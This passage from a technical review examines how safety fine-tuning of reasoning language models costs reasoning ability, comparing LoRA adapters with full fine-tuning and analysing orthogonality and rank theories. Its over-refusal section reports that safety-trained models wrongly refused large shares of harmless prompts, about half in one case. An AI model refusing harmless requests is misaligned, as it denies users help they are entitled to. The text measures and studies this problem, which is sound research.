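Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation for the tax begins with the stable rank of the update. If σ1, σ2, … are the singular values of a matrix, in descending order, its stable rank is

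(σ1² + σ2² + …) / σ1²

Ordinary rank counts every direction in which a matrix acts, however weakly, while stable rank gives little weight to weak ones. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101 but a stable rank of 2. For full fine-tuning of the 14B model, the stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers. Refusal seems to need very few directions, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the other directions caused the damage.

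The measurement is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Stable rank doesn't depend on the size of an update, since doubling every entry leaves it unchanged. Full fine-tuning may have hurt reasoning because its update was larger, spread over more directions, or both.

Varying the adapter's rank is a better test. On the 14B model, reasoning accuracy generally declined as the rank rose, although it changed little from rank 1 to rank 8. Safety fell between ranks 4 and 64, but full fine-tuning was safer than the rank-64 adapter. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and accuracy on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

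The factor α/r complicates this result, as it did for Mou and colleagues. Xue and Mirzasoleiman give α as 16, so the factor would be 16 at rank 1 and 0.25 at rank 64. A weaker update could explain why the rank-64 adapter was less safe, but it should also have harmed the model's reasoning less, and reasoning instead got worse. This gives some support to the idea that extra directions are themselves harmful, though it comes from a single model. Mou and colleagues found the opposite on instruction-tuned models, where very low ranks reduced ability slightly more.

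The 14B model has 48 layers with three MLP matrices each, so the rank-1 adapter consists of 144 separate updates, not one direction for the whole model. These updates contain about 2.7 million trainable parameters in total, roughly one for every 5,400 weights in the model.

In each MLP layer, the up-projection and gate projection each map the input to a longer vector. The layer applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's output, multiplies the result entry by entry with the up-projection's output, and uses the down-projection to return the product to the original length. An adapter on only the up-projections often matched one on the full MLP and did better on both programming tests. Adapters on only the gate projections or only the down-projections did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman have no explanation for this and did not test other architectures.

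They then restricted the up-projection adapter to 16 layers at a time. Layers 17–32 gave a better trade-off than layers 5–20 or 25–40. The adapter on layers 17–32 matched the full 48-layer adapter on AIME and GPQA and did slightly worse on programming. It has only about 300,000 trainable parameters. The experiment doesn't locate refusal very precisely, because the three ranges overlap. Half of layers 17–32 are also in the 25–40 range, and only layers 21–24 appear in no other range.

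Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, approached the same question without training anything. RealSafe-R1-7B is DeepSeek's 7B model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. Zong and colleagues copied parts of its weights into the original model and tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the original answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse eight. A pair of Llama models showed the same pattern.

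This supports Xue and Mirzasoleiman's choice of MLP layers, which they made without testing an attention-only adapter. But the comparison is uneven because the MLP matrices in this architecture have about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices.

The two papers agree less on depth. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights of four layers at a time, layers 8–11 produced the most refusals (13), followed by layers 20–23 (11). Their model has 28 layers, so layers 8–11 correspond to roughly layers 14–20 in a 48-layer model. Most of that range falls in the group that Xue and Mirzasoleiman called early, which did worse in their experiment, so the two results differ somewhat and "middle layers" describes them only loosely.

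### Jailbreaks and a failure on a small model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, so their safety scores measure how a model responds to plainly harmful requests. Such scores can be misleading. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7B model, the same model Xue and Mirzasoleiman used. Both versions always responded safely when a harmful request appeared openly in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments.

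Xie and colleagues' results on jailbreaks are more encouraging. They had the model rewrite the answers in DirectRefusal in its own words, then trained a rank-16 adapter on the result. With the adapter, 97.2% of the model's answers to WildJailbreak prompts were safe. Most of Mou and colleagues' adapters did worse on prompts from the same collection, even though DirectRefusal consists of plain requests.

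LoRA also didn't work well on every model Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried. It gave no good trade-off between safety and ability on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning alone can't be the reason, because Mou and colleagues reported good results on four instruction-tuned models.

Size is the most obvious difference, since Mou and colleagues' smallest models had 7 billion parameters. A smaller model has narrower weight matrices and so fewer available directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory predicts an advantage for LoRA when refusal needs few dimensions and the model's existing abilities need many, and a 1.5B model may not meet the second condition. But the trend between 7 and 14 billion parameters is the opposite, since the 14B Qwen model lost slightly more ability than the 7B one in both studies.

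The two studies also used different tests of ability, and Zhou and colleagues' adapter looked harmless on one test and destructive on another. If Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests were more sensitive to refusals or changes of format, the same kind of adapter would look worse on them.

The training data could also matter. Mou and colleagues' jailbreak prompts give a model more varied examples of what to refuse than plain requests do. A small model trained on less varied data may more easily learn to refuse nearly everything. Separating these explanations would require training Qwen models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same dataset and running the same tests on each. Until then, the failure is a good reason not to assume that the method works on small models.

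### The effect of the training data

Xie and colleagues think unfamiliar wording is the main cause of the tax. Safety datasets usually contain answers written by people or another model, and training on them pulls a reasoning model away from its own way of writing. To avoid this, they have the model restate each safety thought and answer in its own words. If a restatement is too long or comments on the task, they use the original text instead.

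Full fine-tuning of s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal reduced its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten version reduced it only to 48.7%. The average share of safe answers was 96.3% with the rewritten data and 99.5% with the original. Changing the wording therefore avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss without restricting the rank of the update.

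They also trained rank-16 adapters on both versions using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits. With the rewritten data, the adapter scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. Both scores are higher than those from full fine-tuning on the same data, which is some of the best independent evidence that an adapter can avoid the tax. However, the adapter used a learning rate of 1e-5, while full fine-tuning used 5e-5.

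Training an adapter on the original DirectRefusal data left the model's average safety score unchanged at 38.3%. This seems to contradict Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who got safe models from the same data with smaller adapters.

Their learning rate was five times higher, and the adapter in Xie and colleagues' run may hardly have changed during training. The model with that adapter matched the untrained model's scores to the decimal on five of eight tests, which suggests very weak training or a fault in the run. Training on the rewritten data worked at the same settings, perhaps because answers in the model's own words need a smaller change in the weights. If so, familiar wording and LoRA may both protect reasoning by keeping the update small.

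Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, provide stronger evidence that low rank isn't enough to preserve reasoning ability. They trained rank-16 adapters on the full SafeChain dataset of about 50,000 examples, plus ordinary reasoning problems meant to protect the model's abilities. Accuracy still fell by 13 to 25 points on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, and by 9 to 15 points on MATH-500.

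They compared this with their own method, SafeReAct, which also uses rank-16 adapters but doesn't train on safe answers. They first remove the neurons most involved in reasoning, which makes the model refuse harmful requests again. They then train an adapter on the intact model so that its activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model. A second term in the loss keeps its activations on about 1,000 reasoning examples close to their original values.

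The table gives Li and colleagues' results on OpenThinker-7B and three of DeepSeek's distilled models. The results for harmful answers come from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful (%), original | Harmful (%), SafeChain | Harmful (%), SafeReAct | GSM8K (%), original | GSM8K (%), SafeChain | GSM8K (%), SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 45 | 8 | 1 | 92 | 71 | 91 |
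| DeepSeek 8B | 33 | 27 | 0 | 88 | 63 | 87 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 23 | 7 | 0 | 94 | 81 | 94 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 | 9 | 0 | 93 | 79 | 91 |

The DeepSeek models are the ones Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained with little or no loss of performance. Their dataset was about one-fiftieth the size of SafeChain and had only a short fixed thought in each answer. A rank-16 adapter can evidently damage a model badly if it is trained for long enough on unsuitable data. SafeReAct avoided this damage, but its second loss term depends on reasoning examples, so it doesn't show that safety-only data are enough.

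According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the ThinkSafe method trains an adapter on refusals that the model itself writes when instructed to refuse. A separate guard model filters out bad refusals, and one variant also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to their original distribution.

### Over-refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for over-refusal, and their mathematics and programming scores would hardly reveal it. There is good reason to worry about it with the DirectRefusal dataset. After full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues' 7B model wrongly refused 50.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 0%. Training on only ten examples still produced a rate of 48.2%, so less training does not reliably prevent over-refusal.

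Other safety data for reasoning models have similar effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that training on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 filtered safety examples, raised the false refusal rate of DeepSeek's 7B model on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%. SafePath, which trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety statement, raised it to 41.2%.

Zong and colleagues' hybrids suggest that putting the adapter in the MLP layers will not solve the problem. They collected 100 harmless prompts that RealSafe refused and the original model answered. Copying the MLP weights brought over 33 of these false refusals, while copying the attention weights brought over two. The 33% isn't an ordinary over-refusal rate, because they chose only prompts on which the two models disagreed. The result still shows that the weights that carry correct refusals also carry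 many of the mistaken ones.

Changing fewer layers may help a little. On a smaller set of paired prompts, leaving out the MLP weights of the first four layers raised correct refusals from 19 to 24 out of 30 and lowered false refusals from 11 to 9.

With suitable training, adapters can avoid over-refusal. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 3–4% after SafeReAct, compared with 2–3% before. Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard refusal phrases, which would miss any worded differently. SafeReAct's second loss term may well prevent false refusals, and training on DirectRefusal alone has no comparable term.

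### Larger models and reinforcement learning

There is little evidence on adapters for models above 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues applied SafeReAct to two 32B reasoning models and reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench from 23% to 2% in one and from 27% to 3% in the other. They didn't report reasoning scores for either model, so the effect on reasoning is unknown. Xie and colleagues measured both safety and reasoning at this size, but they used full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. Training on their rewritten data lowered average reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 60.1%, while training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered it to 47.0%.

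All these comparisons also use supervised training, whereas developers of large reasoning models often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman expect theirs to, but did not test this.

Sun and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning to try to reduce the safety tax. They first fine-tune the model to reason about safety, then select training requests of moderate difficulty, and then train with several rewards that a program can check. Their method changes the examples and the rewards, so it leaves open whether a low-rank adapter would protect reasoning under the same training.

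## What orthogonality would guarantee in theory

The training comparisons leave open why adapters often preserve a model's abilities. Orthogonality is one candidate, but researchers use the word for three different conditions on the safety update ΔW:

- The weight condition: the input directions of ΔW are perpendicular to the leading singular directions of the original weights W0.
- The activation condition: ΔWx = 0 for every activation x that a layer receives while the model uses the ability in question.
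- The gradient condition: the update is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss on that ability.

Of the three conditions, only the activation condition ensures that a layer's output on those activations stays the same. Mou and colleagues rely on the weight condition, which is the easiest to check because it needs only the two weight matrices. It therefore does not account for which inputs the model receives.

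### The derivation and its gap

Mou and colleagues split an input x into two parts. One part, x0, lies in the span of V0, the input directions of the original weights. The other, xΔ, lies in the span of VΔ, the input directions of the update. The updated matrix then gives

(W0 + ΔW)x = W0x0 + W0xΔ + ΔWx0 + ΔWxΔ

The two middle terms are cross terms, in which one matrix acts on the other's part of the input. Mou and colleagues argue that if VΔᵀV0 ≈ 0, both cross terms vanish and the output is about W0x0 + ΔWxΔ. They conclude that orthogonal subspaces "guarantee non-interference".

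The conclusion would follow if V0 contained every input direction to which W0 responds. In the derivation, V0 is an n by n matrix, where n is the length of the input, so its columns are a complete set of n perpendicular directions. Every possible input is a combination of these columns, so no non-zero update can be orthogonal to all of them. For any direction of length 1 in VΔ, the squares of its overlaps with the n columns add up to 1, although with n = 4096 the overlaps could all be as small as 0.016.

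The problem affects any weight matrix that gives a nonzero output for every input direction, as a square matrix of full rank does. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, such as the down-projection in an MLP layer, must map some input directions to zero. An update could be limited to those directions, but LoRA's formula doesn't require this.

When they measure overlap, Mou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only the leading directions of W0, eight by default. The condition can then hold, but the derivation no longer works. ΔWx0 vanishes because x0 now lies in the span of eight directions that the update maps to zero, but W0xΔ need not vanish, because W0 also acts on the directions left out of V0. W0xΔ can be up to σ9 times as long as xΔ, where σ9 is the ninth-largest singular value of W0. The two sets of eight directions also span at most 16 dimensions, so an input with thousands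 of dimensions generally has a large part that belongs to neither x0 nor xΔ.

Even if both cross terms were zero, the final expression would still contain ΔWxΔ, which the original model did not produce. The output for an ordinary request is unchanged only if ΔWxΔ is zero for that request. This depends on the activations that ordinary requests cause, which cannot be determined from the singular directions of W0 and ΔW.

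### A small counterexample

Suppose the matrix W0 = diag(10, 1, 0.1) multiplies the first coordinate of an input by 10, the second by 1 and the third by 0.1. Its singular directions are the inputs e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and e3 = (0, 0, 1). In this example, V0 contains only the leading direction, e1.

A rank-1 update such as 5e1e2ᵀ takes the input's component along e2, multiplies it by 5 and adds the result along e1. The table shows what three such updates do. The overlap is the absolute value of the dot product between the update's input direction and e1.

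| Weights | Overlap with e1 | Output for e1 | Output for e2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | – | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| W0 + 5e1e2ᵀ | 0 | (10, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 0) |
| W0 + 5e3e1ᵀ | 1 | (10, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| W0 + 5e3e2ᵀ | 0 | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 5) |

Suppose a model's mathematical ability depends on inputs along e2. The update 5e1e2ᵀ is orthogonal to the leading direction, yet it changes the output for e2 from (0, 1, 0) to (5, 1, 0). The update 5e3e1ᵀ lies entirely on the leading direction but leaves the output for e2 unchanged. An overlap score would rate the first update as safe and the second as dangerous, even though only the first harms the model's mathematical ability.

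A direction with a small singular value can matter a great deal if important activations have large components along it, because its contribution to the output is its singular value multiplied by the input's component along it. With the W0 above, the input (0.01, 5, 0) gives (0.1, 5, 0), so nearly all of the output comes from the second direction. This weakens one possible defence of the weight condition, which is that abilities probably depend on the leading directions because W0 amplifies those the most. Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, start from this premise and hold that essential knowledge is concentrated in those directions.

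Xiong and Xie also show that the weight condition has to cover both inputs and outputs. They prove that an update leaves the top k singular triples (each an input direction, its singular value and its output direction) exactly unchanged if it maps the top k input directions to zero and adds nothing along the top k output directions.

The update 5e1e2ᵀ illustrates this, because it writes to e1 but does not read from it. The output for e1 stays at (10, 0, 0), but e1 is no longer a singular direction of the matrix. The strongest input direction is now about 27 degrees from e1, and its singular value is 11.2 instead of 10.

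The update 5e3e2ᵀ meets the condition on both sides, so the triple for e1 is preserved, but the output for e2 changes to (0, 1, 5). Xiong and Xie's theorem covers only the top k directions, so it would protect a model's abilities only if they used no other directions.

### Leaving the activations unchanged

The activation condition deals directly with the inputs that a layer receives. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply it to safety training. They run general reasoning data through the original model and collect a layer's input activations as the columns of a matrix K, one for each token. If ΔWK = 0, then

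(W0 + ΔW)K = W0K + ΔWK = W0K

so the layer gives exactly the same outputs as before on every token in the sample. The result holds for updates of any size, and it extends to new activations that are combinations of the sampled ones.

The guarantee also carries over from one layer to the next. If the first layer's outputs don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before. If the second layer's own update has no effect on those inputs, its outputs don't change either. When every updated matrix meets the condition, the model's final output on the sampled text is identical to what it was before the update.

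Niu and colleagues conclude that an update of this kind does not degrade the model's general capabilities, but this is true only of capabilities whose activations lie in the span of K. If the sample contains mathematics but no medical questions, the activations for medical questions may have components outside the span, and the update can change how the model answers those questions. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are especially at risk, because they may share the components that the update uses to detect harm.

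A broader sample protects more abilities but leaves fewer directions for the safety update. With many more tokens than dimensions, the columns of K usually span the whole space, so only a zero update leaves the outputs for all of them unchanged. Niu and colleagues therefore relax the condition. Each eigenvalue of KKᵀ is the sum of the squared components of the sampled activations along one direction, and they treat directions with eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as if the activations had no component along them.

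The condition then holds only approximately. Summed over all sampled tokens, the squared change in the layer's outputs is at most 0.0005 times the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, which is very small for a modest update. However, later layers now receive slightly different inputs from those in the sample, so the guarantee for the whole model is no longer exact.

The activation condition can also prevent the model from learning to refuse. If the activations from a harmful request lie in the span of K, an update that meets the condition cannot change the model's response to that request. A question about making a poison, for example, shares much of its language and chemistry with harmless questions. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient, which is the safety gradient with its protected part removed, does not make the safety objective worse. But the step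 does not improve the objective either if the whole gradient lies in the protected span. Whether the activations from harmful requests have a large enough component outside that span for the model to learn to refuse is an empirical question.

### Staying perpendicular to the gradient

A developer usually measures ability with a benchmark score, which is hard to use as a constraint during training because it often can't be differentiated. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues use the loss on a set of reference data as a substitute. They then constrain training so that the reference loss stays the same to first order. If θ stands for all the model's weights, Δ for the update and L for the reference loss, the loss after the update is

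L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇L is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. An update perpendicular to the gradient makes the middle term zero but leaves the last one. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* uses the same expansion and replaces the last term with (M/2)‖Δ‖², where M is the largest curvature and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update. Doubling the update can therefore quadruple the damage that the gradient condition doesn't control.

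The diagonal example shows how little protection this can give. Let the loss be the squared distance between the output for e2 and its correct value, (0, 1, 0). The original matrix gets this output right, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. Every update is perpendicular to a zero gradient, so the update 5e1e2ᵀ meets the gradient condition as well as the weight condition, yet it raises the loss from 0 to 25. An update one-tenth the size raises it to only 0.25.

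Real models come close to this case when they already do well on the reference data. Their gradient is then small, and most of the damage from a large update comes from curvature, so keeping the update small may matter more than its angle to the gradient.

The activation condition implies the gradient condition when both use the same data. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. To first order, the update changes the loss on that token by δᵀΔWx, which is zero whenever ΔWx = 0. The reverse doesn't hold, because an update can change the outputs for many tokens and still be perpendicular to the overall gradient if increases in the loss on some tokens cancel decreases on others.

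Angles between gradients have also been an unreliable guide to forgetting. *Subspace Geometry* models forgetting as 1.93 sin²φ − 0.07, where φ is the smallest angle between the gradient subspaces of two tasks. The formula fits the synthetic tasks very closely, but in it forgetting rises with the angle and is greatest when the tasks are orthogonal, which is the opposite of what the expansion suggests. The proposed explanation is that more diverse tasks in these experiments were also easier to forget. On pairs of image-classification tasks, forgetting tended to fall as the angle grew, with a correlation of −0.51.

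### A theory based on rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman instead attribute LoRA's success to its limit on rank. They analyse linear regression, where a single matrix W maps inputs to outputs and training minimises the average squared error. Their analysis uses a base task to represent reasoning and a new task to represent safety.

Each task has its own subspace of inputs that determines the correct output. Inputs also contain weak random noise in all other directions, which the model should ignore. Let Θbase and Θnew be the matrices that solve the two tasks. Both tasks have the same scale, so a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C on either one. Training starts from Θbase and uses only data from the new task.

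According to the first theorem, when full fine-tuning runs to convergence, the loss on the new task falls to zero, but the loss on the base task rises to at least C, which is no better than always outputting zero. This happens because inputs for the new task contain weak noise along the directions of the base task. Θbase turns this noise into errors, and training removes them by deleting Θbase entirely.

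This happens even though the two tasks use perfectly orthogonal inputs, so in this model orthogonality between tasks does not protect the base task. It also cannot explain why LoRA does better than full fine-tuning, because the tasks are equally orthogonal under both methods.

The result depends on training to convergence. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's formula for gradient descent implies that, when the noise is weak, the model learns the new task much faster than it loses the old one. Suppose the new task's signal has a scale of 1, its noise has a scale of 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then reduces the remaining error in the new task's matrix by 20% but shrinks Θbase by only 0.2%. After 30 steps, the model has learned 99.9% of Θnew and kept 94% of Θbase. Θbase would take about 2,300 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size. In this linear model, full fine-tuning with early stopping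 would therefore do well on both tasks. In their checkpoints of real models, full fine-tuning improved safety but reduced reasoning accuracy. The earliest checkpoint came after a full pass through the data, so these results don't test stopping sooner.

The other two theorems cover LoRA, also at convergence. They use the intrinsic dimension of a matrix, which is another name for its stable rank. An adapter of rank r has a loss on the new task of at least

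C · (1 − r / intrinsic dimension of Θnew)

or zero, if this is negative. An adapter of rank 8 could therefore not learn a task with an intrinsic dimension of 40, because its loss would be at least 80% of C.

If the adapter has at least the rank of Θnew, it can learn the new task almost perfectly. Under an extra assumption that the new task's signal is strong enough relative to its noise, the loss on the base task is then at most about

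C · (excess rank) / (intrinsic dimension of Θbase)

The excess rank is the adapter's rank minus the rank of Θnew. If Θnew has rank 1 and the adapter has rank 5, the excess is 4. The loss is then at most 3.4% of C for a base task of intrinsic dimension 118.5, and at most 26% for one of dimension 15.5. For a dimension of 1.2, the bound is more than 300% of C, so it offers no protection.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations with these three dimensions and looked for ranks that kept the losses on both tasks at or below 0.05. They found no such rank when the base task had dimension 1.2, a narrow range of ranks at 15.5 and a wide range at 118.5. This result is the basis for their view that LoRA suits reasoning models.

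The proof also shows that the adapter uses as much of its rank as it needs to learn Θnew and uses the excess to delete the strongest components of Θbase, since those turn noise into the largest errors. The excess part of the update therefore lies exactly along the leading singular directions of the original weights.

This is the opposite of Mou and colleagues' explanation, in which the adapter does no harm because it is almost perpendicular to those directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory implies that an adapter with spare rank would overlap with them completely, and that the model keeps its abilities because many other directions remain. Both accounts could be right about different adapters. An adapter with no spare rank, or one whose training stopped well before convergence, need not overlap with the leading directions at all.

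Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume, rather than derive, that the two tasks use orthogonal inputs, so their theory can't serve as evidence that safety and reasoning are orthogonal in a real model. The assumption is also strong. Harmful requests and mathematics problems are both written in ordinary language, and a model has to work out the meaning of both, so their activations probably have a lot in common. If the inputs overlap, the update has to change outputs in directions that the base task also uses, and the limit on the loss no longer applies.

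The two dimensions are also uncertain. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from the complexity of reasoning that it is high-dimensional, but they don't measure the intrinsic dimension of either skill in a language model. The theory gives a plausible reason to prefer low ranks, but its formula can't yet predict how much a particular adapter will reduce reasoning ability.

### Random updates and curved paths

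A simpler reason to expect little interference is that two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make this argument precise but argue that it is falsely reassuring. They study the reverse of the safety tax, in which fine-tuning a safe model on a harmless task weakens its refusals.

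The argument starts with an update in a random direction. If the model has n weights and safety depends on a d-dimensional subspace, then on average a share d/n of the update's energy, or squared length, falls in that subspace. This is because the direction is equally likely to point any way, so each of the n perpendicular axes gets 1/n of the energy on average. For a single matrix with 16.8 million entries and 1,000 sensitive directions, the share is about 0.006%. Large departures from the average become very unlikely as d grows.

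The same arithmetic applies to the input directions in the weight condition. A random direction in a 4096-dimensional input space has about 0.2% of its energy in any eight chosen directions. An update unrelated to safety would therefore also be nearly perpendicular to the eight leading directions of W0, so a low overlap means little unless it is compared with this chance level.

Springer and colleagues give two reasons why real fine-tuning doesn't behave like a random update. The gradients follow the structure of the task, so they can favour sensitive directions. They also change as the weights change, so an update that starts out perpendicular to those directions may not stay perpendicular.

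A two-dimensional example shows how the second effect works. Let p be the distance moved along a direction that improves mathematics, and q the distance moved along a direction to which refusal is sensitive. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −p − kpq, where k is a positive constant, and training starts at p = q = 0. The gradient there has no component along q, so training at first moves only along p. Once p is above zero, increasing q also lowers the loss, so training starts to move along q as well. After a short time t, p is about t and q is about kt²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λq², where λ is the curvature along q, the damage is about λk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

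Springer and colleagues generalise this to a model with many weights. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which captures how much the model's output probabilities change when its weights move slightly. They argue that refusals are at risk when the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the path towards them. They prove that movement into the sensitive subspace then grows at least as fast as t² early in training, once it outpaces any small initial overlap. From this they derive a law in which damage grows as t⁴.

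The last step of the proof is incomplete. Springer and colleagues approximate the damage with a quadratic formula and allow an error proportional to t³. Early in training, when t is small, this error can be larger than the t⁴ damage that the law predicts, and could cancel it. The two-dimensional example doesn't have this problem, because its damage formula is exact. The argument that the path can bend into sensitive directions does not depend on the t⁴ law.

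It is uncertain whether the path bends enough to matter in real models. Springer and colleagues did not measure the curvature effect because it takes too much computation for language models. They did fine-tune two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and had another model score their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA training on 100 grade-school mathematics problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63, a severe loss of safety, but left Llama's almost unchanged, at 1.10 compared with 1.11 before. Innocent fine-tuning can therefore damage safety, but it doesn't do so in every model.

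The same reasoning applies to safety training if the roles are swapped. Let p be a direction that improves refusal and q a direction to which performance on mathematics is sensitive. Even if the refusal gradient starts out perpendicular to q, training can still move the model along q, so a check made at the start doesn't show that the finished update is harmless. Mou and colleagues avoid this problem by examining the finished update, which includes the effect of any change in direction during training.

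Curvature also threatens the activation condition less than Springer and colleagues suggest when they list null-space methods among the defences that fail. If every step satisfies ΔWK = 0 exactly in every layer, the sampled activations never change, and the condition remains valid however long training lasts. The remaining risks are small errors that accumulate when the condition holds only approximately, and changes to abilities the sample doesn't cover.

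The prediction of rapid damage is harder to transfer because it requires sensitivity to be concentrated in a few directions, which may be true of refusal. If Xue and Mirzasoleiman are right that reasoning depends on many directions, an update is more likely to touch some of them, but damage to any one should matter less. Safety would then be easier to lose through later training on other tasks than reasoning would be through safety training.

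## Measurements of safety updates and gradients

An update can be perpendicular to the leading directions of the original weights, W0, and still damage a model's abilities. Low overlap could still be a useful sign if it distinguishes safety updates from others, and if models whose updates overlap less keep more of their abilities. Mou and colleagues provide most of the measurements for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They examined the size of each finished update, its effect on the model's activations and its overlap with W0.

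### Size, activations and overlap

The size of an update here is the Frobenius norm of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The adapters' updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning in most layers. Adding general-purpose data to full fine-tuning also made its update much larger, even though the mixed data preserved more ability. The total size of the update therefore can't explain why LoRA preserved more ability than full fine-tuning in these models. DPO changed the weights less than refusal training did, in line with its smaller gains in safety.

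Mou and colleagues measured how training changed each model's activations by running 400 ordinary and jailbreak prompts through it before and after. They calculated the distance between the old and new hidden states (the vectors that pass from one layer to the next) at the last token. LoRA refusal training moved the hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on ordinary prompts, but more on jailbreaks.

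This is what a developer would want, and it is more relevant to preserved ability than an angle between weights. But the measurement covers only one token per prompt, so it could miss changes that build up over a long answer. The ordinary prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, so they provide little evidence about harmless requests that sound harmful.

To measure overlap, the researchers took the eight leading input directions of ΔW and of W0. They multiplied the two sets to get the 8 by 8 matrix VΔᵀV0, in which each entry is the cosine of the angle between one direction from each set. They used the largest entry as the overlap score, calculated it for every attention and MLP matrix, and reported the five highest scores for each trained model. The scores were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

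The largest entry is a rough measure because it depends on which directions are used to describe each subspace. Two identical eight-dimensional subspaces can score as low as 0.35 if each direction used for one overlaps equally with all eight used for the other. A low score is more informative. If no entry exceeds 0.1, the squares of all 64 entries add up to at most 0.64, compared with 8 for identical subspaces. The adapters' input directions were therefore nearly perpendicular to the eight leading directions of W0.

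The score is also not quite comparable between the two methods. It covers the whole update of a rank-8 adapter, which has only eight input directions, but only the strongest eight of the thousands of directions that full fine-tuning can change.

### The chance level

Mou and colleagues compare the adapters' scores with those of full fine-tuning, but not with the scores that random directions would get, which can be calculated. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Llama-3.1-8B, six of the seven attention and MLP matrices in each layer take inputs of length 4,096, so for these matrices the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

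The largest of 64 such values, ignoring their signs, is typically about 0.04. The model has six matrices of this kind in each of its 32 layers, and the largest value across all 192 is typically about 0.06. The fifth-highest matrix would still score about 0.055. The remaining matrix in each layer has 14,336 inputs, so its chance level is lower. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and most of its matrices have 3,584 inputs, which raises the highest expected score slightly, to about 0.07.

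A score below 0.1 is therefore close to what an adapter with random input directions would get. It rules out a strong overlap with the leading directions of W0, but it doesn't show that refusal training steered the adapter away from them. A score of 0.4 is more than 25 standard deviations from zero, so the high overlap of full fine-tuning needs an explanation more than the low overlap of LoRA does.

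### Why an adapter's directions may be almost random

The first training step suggests one. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, derive it for both methods. Let X hold a layer's input activations, one column per token, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and let η be the learning rate. After one step of gradient descent, the updates are

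full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηGXᵀ

LoRA: ΔW = −η(α/r)²GXᵀA0ᵀA0

where A0 is the random matrix from which A starts. In full fine-tuning, the input directions of the update are combinations of the activations. Activations for different texts probably share a few strong directions, and the leading input directions of W0 may well line up with them, since the model learned W0 from such activations. A high overlap would then be the normal result of full fine-tuning on almost any data.

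In LoRA, the input directions of the update BA always lie in the space spanned by the rows of A. The first update is therefore confined to the r random directions in A0, the initial value of A, and later updates can use other directions only if A changes. If A stays close to A0, the overlap stays close to chance, whatever the training data.

There is some evidence that A stays close to its random starting values. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on several tasks with RoBERTa-large, an older model with 355 million parameters. Adapters that started from the same random A ended with similar A matrices even when they learned different tasks, while different starting values led to different A matrices even on the same task. The B matrices depended on the task rather than on the random start. Zhu and colleagues also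 found that an adapter with a frozen random A can do about as well as one that trains both matrices. Such an adapter would have chance-level overlap with W0 whether it learned to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them.

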